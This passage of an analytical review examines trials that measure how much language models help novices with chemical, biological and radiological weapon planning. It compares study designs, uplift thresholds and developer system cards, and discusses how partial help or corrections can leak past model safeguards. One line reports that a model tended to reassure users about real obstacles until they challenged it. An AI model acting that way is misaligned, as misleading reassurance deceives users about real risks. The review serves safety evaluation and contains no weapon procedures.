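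The outcomes differ too. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores across separate problems, whereas Hong and colleagues' main outcome required success at three tasks. If models raised a novice's chance of success on each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4% to 12.5%. With 76 people in each group, that would mean about five successes without a model and ten with one, a difference that could easily be random variation.

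Newer models might help novices more in the laboratory. In a reanalysis of what novices and models wrote to each other, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than the ones in the trial. They conclude that lack of hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, wasn't the only thing holding novices back. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and draw on their team's own years in laboratories to warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. Neither group tested whether better advice would have raised the success rate.

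A user's skill could also matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect of earlier experience with biology or with models on the benefit in the cell task, but their trial was too small to rule one out. The pilot trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was even smaller, with ten participants, and one more person completed the work with ChatGPT and the internet than with the internet alone.

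### Making a plan and improving one

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, separately measured help with making a plan from scratch ("generative uplift") and help with improving an existing one ("revisionist uplift").

Their trial had 527 novices, although the published group sizes add up to 531. Each participant wrote a hypothetical plan in one of four weapon domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. The other two groups worked for only one day, one without the model and one with it. To measure generative uplift, the researchers compared first-day plans made with and without the model. To measure revisionist uplift, they compared the first group's plans before and after revision.

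Sixty-seven experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Facilitators had removed remarks such as "the LLM told me", but writing style may still have revealed a model's help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists.

Revisionist uplift is the closest measure in a human trial to leakage through confirmed guesses and corrected mistakes, but it can also include entirely new material added during revision with a model.

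The design also has no proper control group, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Participants had six hours on the first day and four more on the second. Extra time and a night's sleep may improve a plan without any help, but under this design that improvement would be attributed to the model.

Gupta and colleagues report material uplift, meaning a gain that met their rule for size and significance, only in the radiological domain. Experts also judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of cases in biology and up to 69% in chemistry, so all four domains passed the 10% bar. This second measure doesn't show uplift, since the experts rated only work done with the model.

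A third measure compared the experts' estimates of the plans' chances of success with the success rate of real past attempts. It also had no control group, and its threshold differed between domains. The model-assisted radiological plans had an average estimate of 23%, which was above the radiological threshold of 7% but would have been below the biological threshold of 26%.

All these scores are experts' opinions of written plans that nobody carried out. They also come from tests of a pre-release model. The developers later changed its training and filters to address the radiological result, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

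### How the rule can miss correction

To count as material uplift, a gain on at least one measure had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and equal to at least 10% of the measure's scale. Generative and revisionist uplift both had to meet these two conditions on the same measure.

A model that only corrects mistakes could therefore pass as safe. Suppose novices who use a baking assistant from the start write recipes that score 5.2 out of 10, compared with 5.0 for novices without it. Other novices start with a draft that scores 5.0, and the assistant's corrections raise it to 7.0. The gain from correction is twice the required size, but the assistant shows no material uplift under the rule because novices who used it from the start gained only 0.2 points.

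Similarly, in the chemical domain, revising with the model improved the operational side of the plans, such as the practical arrangements, but the technical scores showed no uplift, and the domain didn't meet the rule. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

Requiring both kinds of uplift protects against false alarms, which is useful when the revisionist comparison can't separate the model's help from the effect of extra time. But the rule can miss the kind of help that a partial answer is most likely to give. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that correction matters. Access to models raised the share of responses that showed a major correction by 37 percentage points, though the interval was wide, from 6 to 67. Access did not significantly change how often participants worked out explanations for themselves.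 Language models again counted the corrections and explanations, and the study doesn't show that the corrections caused the higher scores.

The 10% requirement can also miss uplift when success is rare. Technical experts gave the average model-assisted biological plan a 7% chance of working as intended. Even if plans made without the model had no chance of working, the gain on that measure would have been only 7 percentage points, too small to meet the requirement. The biological domain could still have qualified on another measure, such as accuracy.

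For the radiological result, Gupta and colleagues report a significant generative gain on technical measures but give no specifics about a revisionist gain, although the rule required both.

### Trials with and without safeguards

A trial has to compare people who use the safeguarded model with people who have only the internet to measure what leaks through safeguards. A third group with a helpful-only version would show how much the safeguards hold back. Few trials have used a design close to this.

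Anthropic has run several trials comparing a group that had basic internet resources with a group that also had Claude, with its safeguards removed to find the most the model could do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the trial for Claude Opus 4 had 8 to 10 people per group, who worked for up to two days, and Deloitte graded the results. Gupta and colleagues list scores of 2.53 times the control group's for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios estimate what a person could gain if every safeguard failed, not what the same person would learn from a model that refuses and explains why.

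An earlier Anthropic trial from 2024 comes closest to a direct test. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, it had 30 experts in three groups and used two versions of Claude 3, one with ordinary safety training and one helpful-only. The third group presumably worked without a model. The difference in results between the safeguarded group and the third group would include the effect of any partial help and of any full answers that the safeguards failed to stop.

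The trial found no significant uplift, but it can't show that partial help was negligible. With about ten people per group, even a rise from one success to five wouldn't be statistically significant. The participants were also experts, who had less to learn than novices. If the helpful-only version of Claude 3 gave them nothing useful, the safeguarded version had nothing to leak. Gupta and colleagues' account is also inconsistent, because they say elsewhere in the paper that Anthropic's 2024 assessment had no control group.

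| Trial | People | Baseline | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | 30 | Probably a group without a model | Safeguarded and helpful-only |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Internet only | Safeguards removed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Internet only | With safeguards |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Internet only | Safety classifiers off |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Internet only | Pre-release |

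None of these trials measures the effect of partial help separately. Among the larger ones, Zhang and colleagues' study comes closest because its participants used models with safeguards, but its scores combine full answers with hints. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers deter misuse better than refusals. This is conjecture, because the trial did not assign separate groups to receive wrong answers and refusals.

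*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) separates the effect of a provider's own safeguards from that of filters added later, but it measures changes in a model's answers to a benchmark and makes no claim about what people can do.

### Developers' thresholds

Developers use evidence of uplift to decide whether a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known types of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to make a new type.

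Gupta and colleagues show that other developers set different conditions. OpenAI's framework refers to novices. Amazon's is the only one they found that explicitly requires the help with these weapons to be reliable. Meta's baseline includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so it rises as rival models improve. Words such as "significantly" also don't specify the size of the gain, and the 10% rule is one attempt to quantify it.

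Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, included a trial on writing virology protocols. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the card, the group with only internet access averaged 11.6 critical failures and the group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Nobody produced a complete protocol, according to another summary, *Section 2*. Counting failures can show partial progress, but fewer failures do not necessarily mean greater danger. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 6.6 failures, more than the 5.6 averaged by people using the older Opus 4.5, so differences of about one failure may be noise.

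### System cards from autumn 2026

Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. The company treats the model as having crossed the lower threshold, although it isn't certain, and judges that it hasn't crossed the higher one. It tested uplift mostly with an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals had lowered the scores. This makes sense for finding the limits of the model's ability, but it leaves out the explained refusals and partial answers that an ordinary user would see.

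Much of the evidence in the card consists of ratings by experts, who scored uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biology experts' median score was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With such small panels, one expert's opinion can change the overall result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but notes that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, and calls for an independent assessment.

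In a separate exercise, biologists worked with the model on a defensive research problem, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it. No team tried the task without the model, so this is only their opinion. The card also reports that the model tended to reassure users about real obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors. A correct hint may therefore be more useful to someone with training, who can better tell it from a wrong one.

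OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports how often the model's responses comply with OpenAI's safety policies. As in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, permitted general guidance counts as compliant no matter how much it teaches the user. OpenAI tested the model without the additional safeguards it has in deployment, so the rate describes the model's own behaviour and doesn't measure uplift for a person.

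The newest trial is in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Ten people worked for five hours with Beam, a new model, and ten others with Kimi K3, an existing one, without knowing which model they had. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't support this. Participants could use only their assigned model, and no group worked with the internet alone, so the trial could show whether one model helped more than the other but not whether both helped or neither did. With 20 people, it could detect only a very large difference between the models.

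### Reporting standards

Readers can assess trials like these only if developers publish enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological evaluations. Gupta and colleagues report that when the standard's creators checked existing model reports, none met all the criteria.

The standard's appendix on human trials draws on interviews with people who have run them. Several recommended testing a task on a few people before recruiting many. Pilots help, but Hong and colleagues did pilot work and still expected almost three times the success rate that their internet-only group achieved. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials for hard laboratory work. The appendix also recommends ethical review and an expert advisory board, because participants could get hurt and a trial may need a safer substitute for the dangerous task.

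RAND's 2025 paper *RCTs for human-AI evaluation* covers the methods of such trials. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, the main difficulties are recruiting suitable people, making the task realistic and including enough participants to detect an effect. Solving one can make another worse. Eight weeks of laboratory work is more realistic than a day of writing plans, but it costs far more per person, and Hong and colleagues' 153 participants were still too few.
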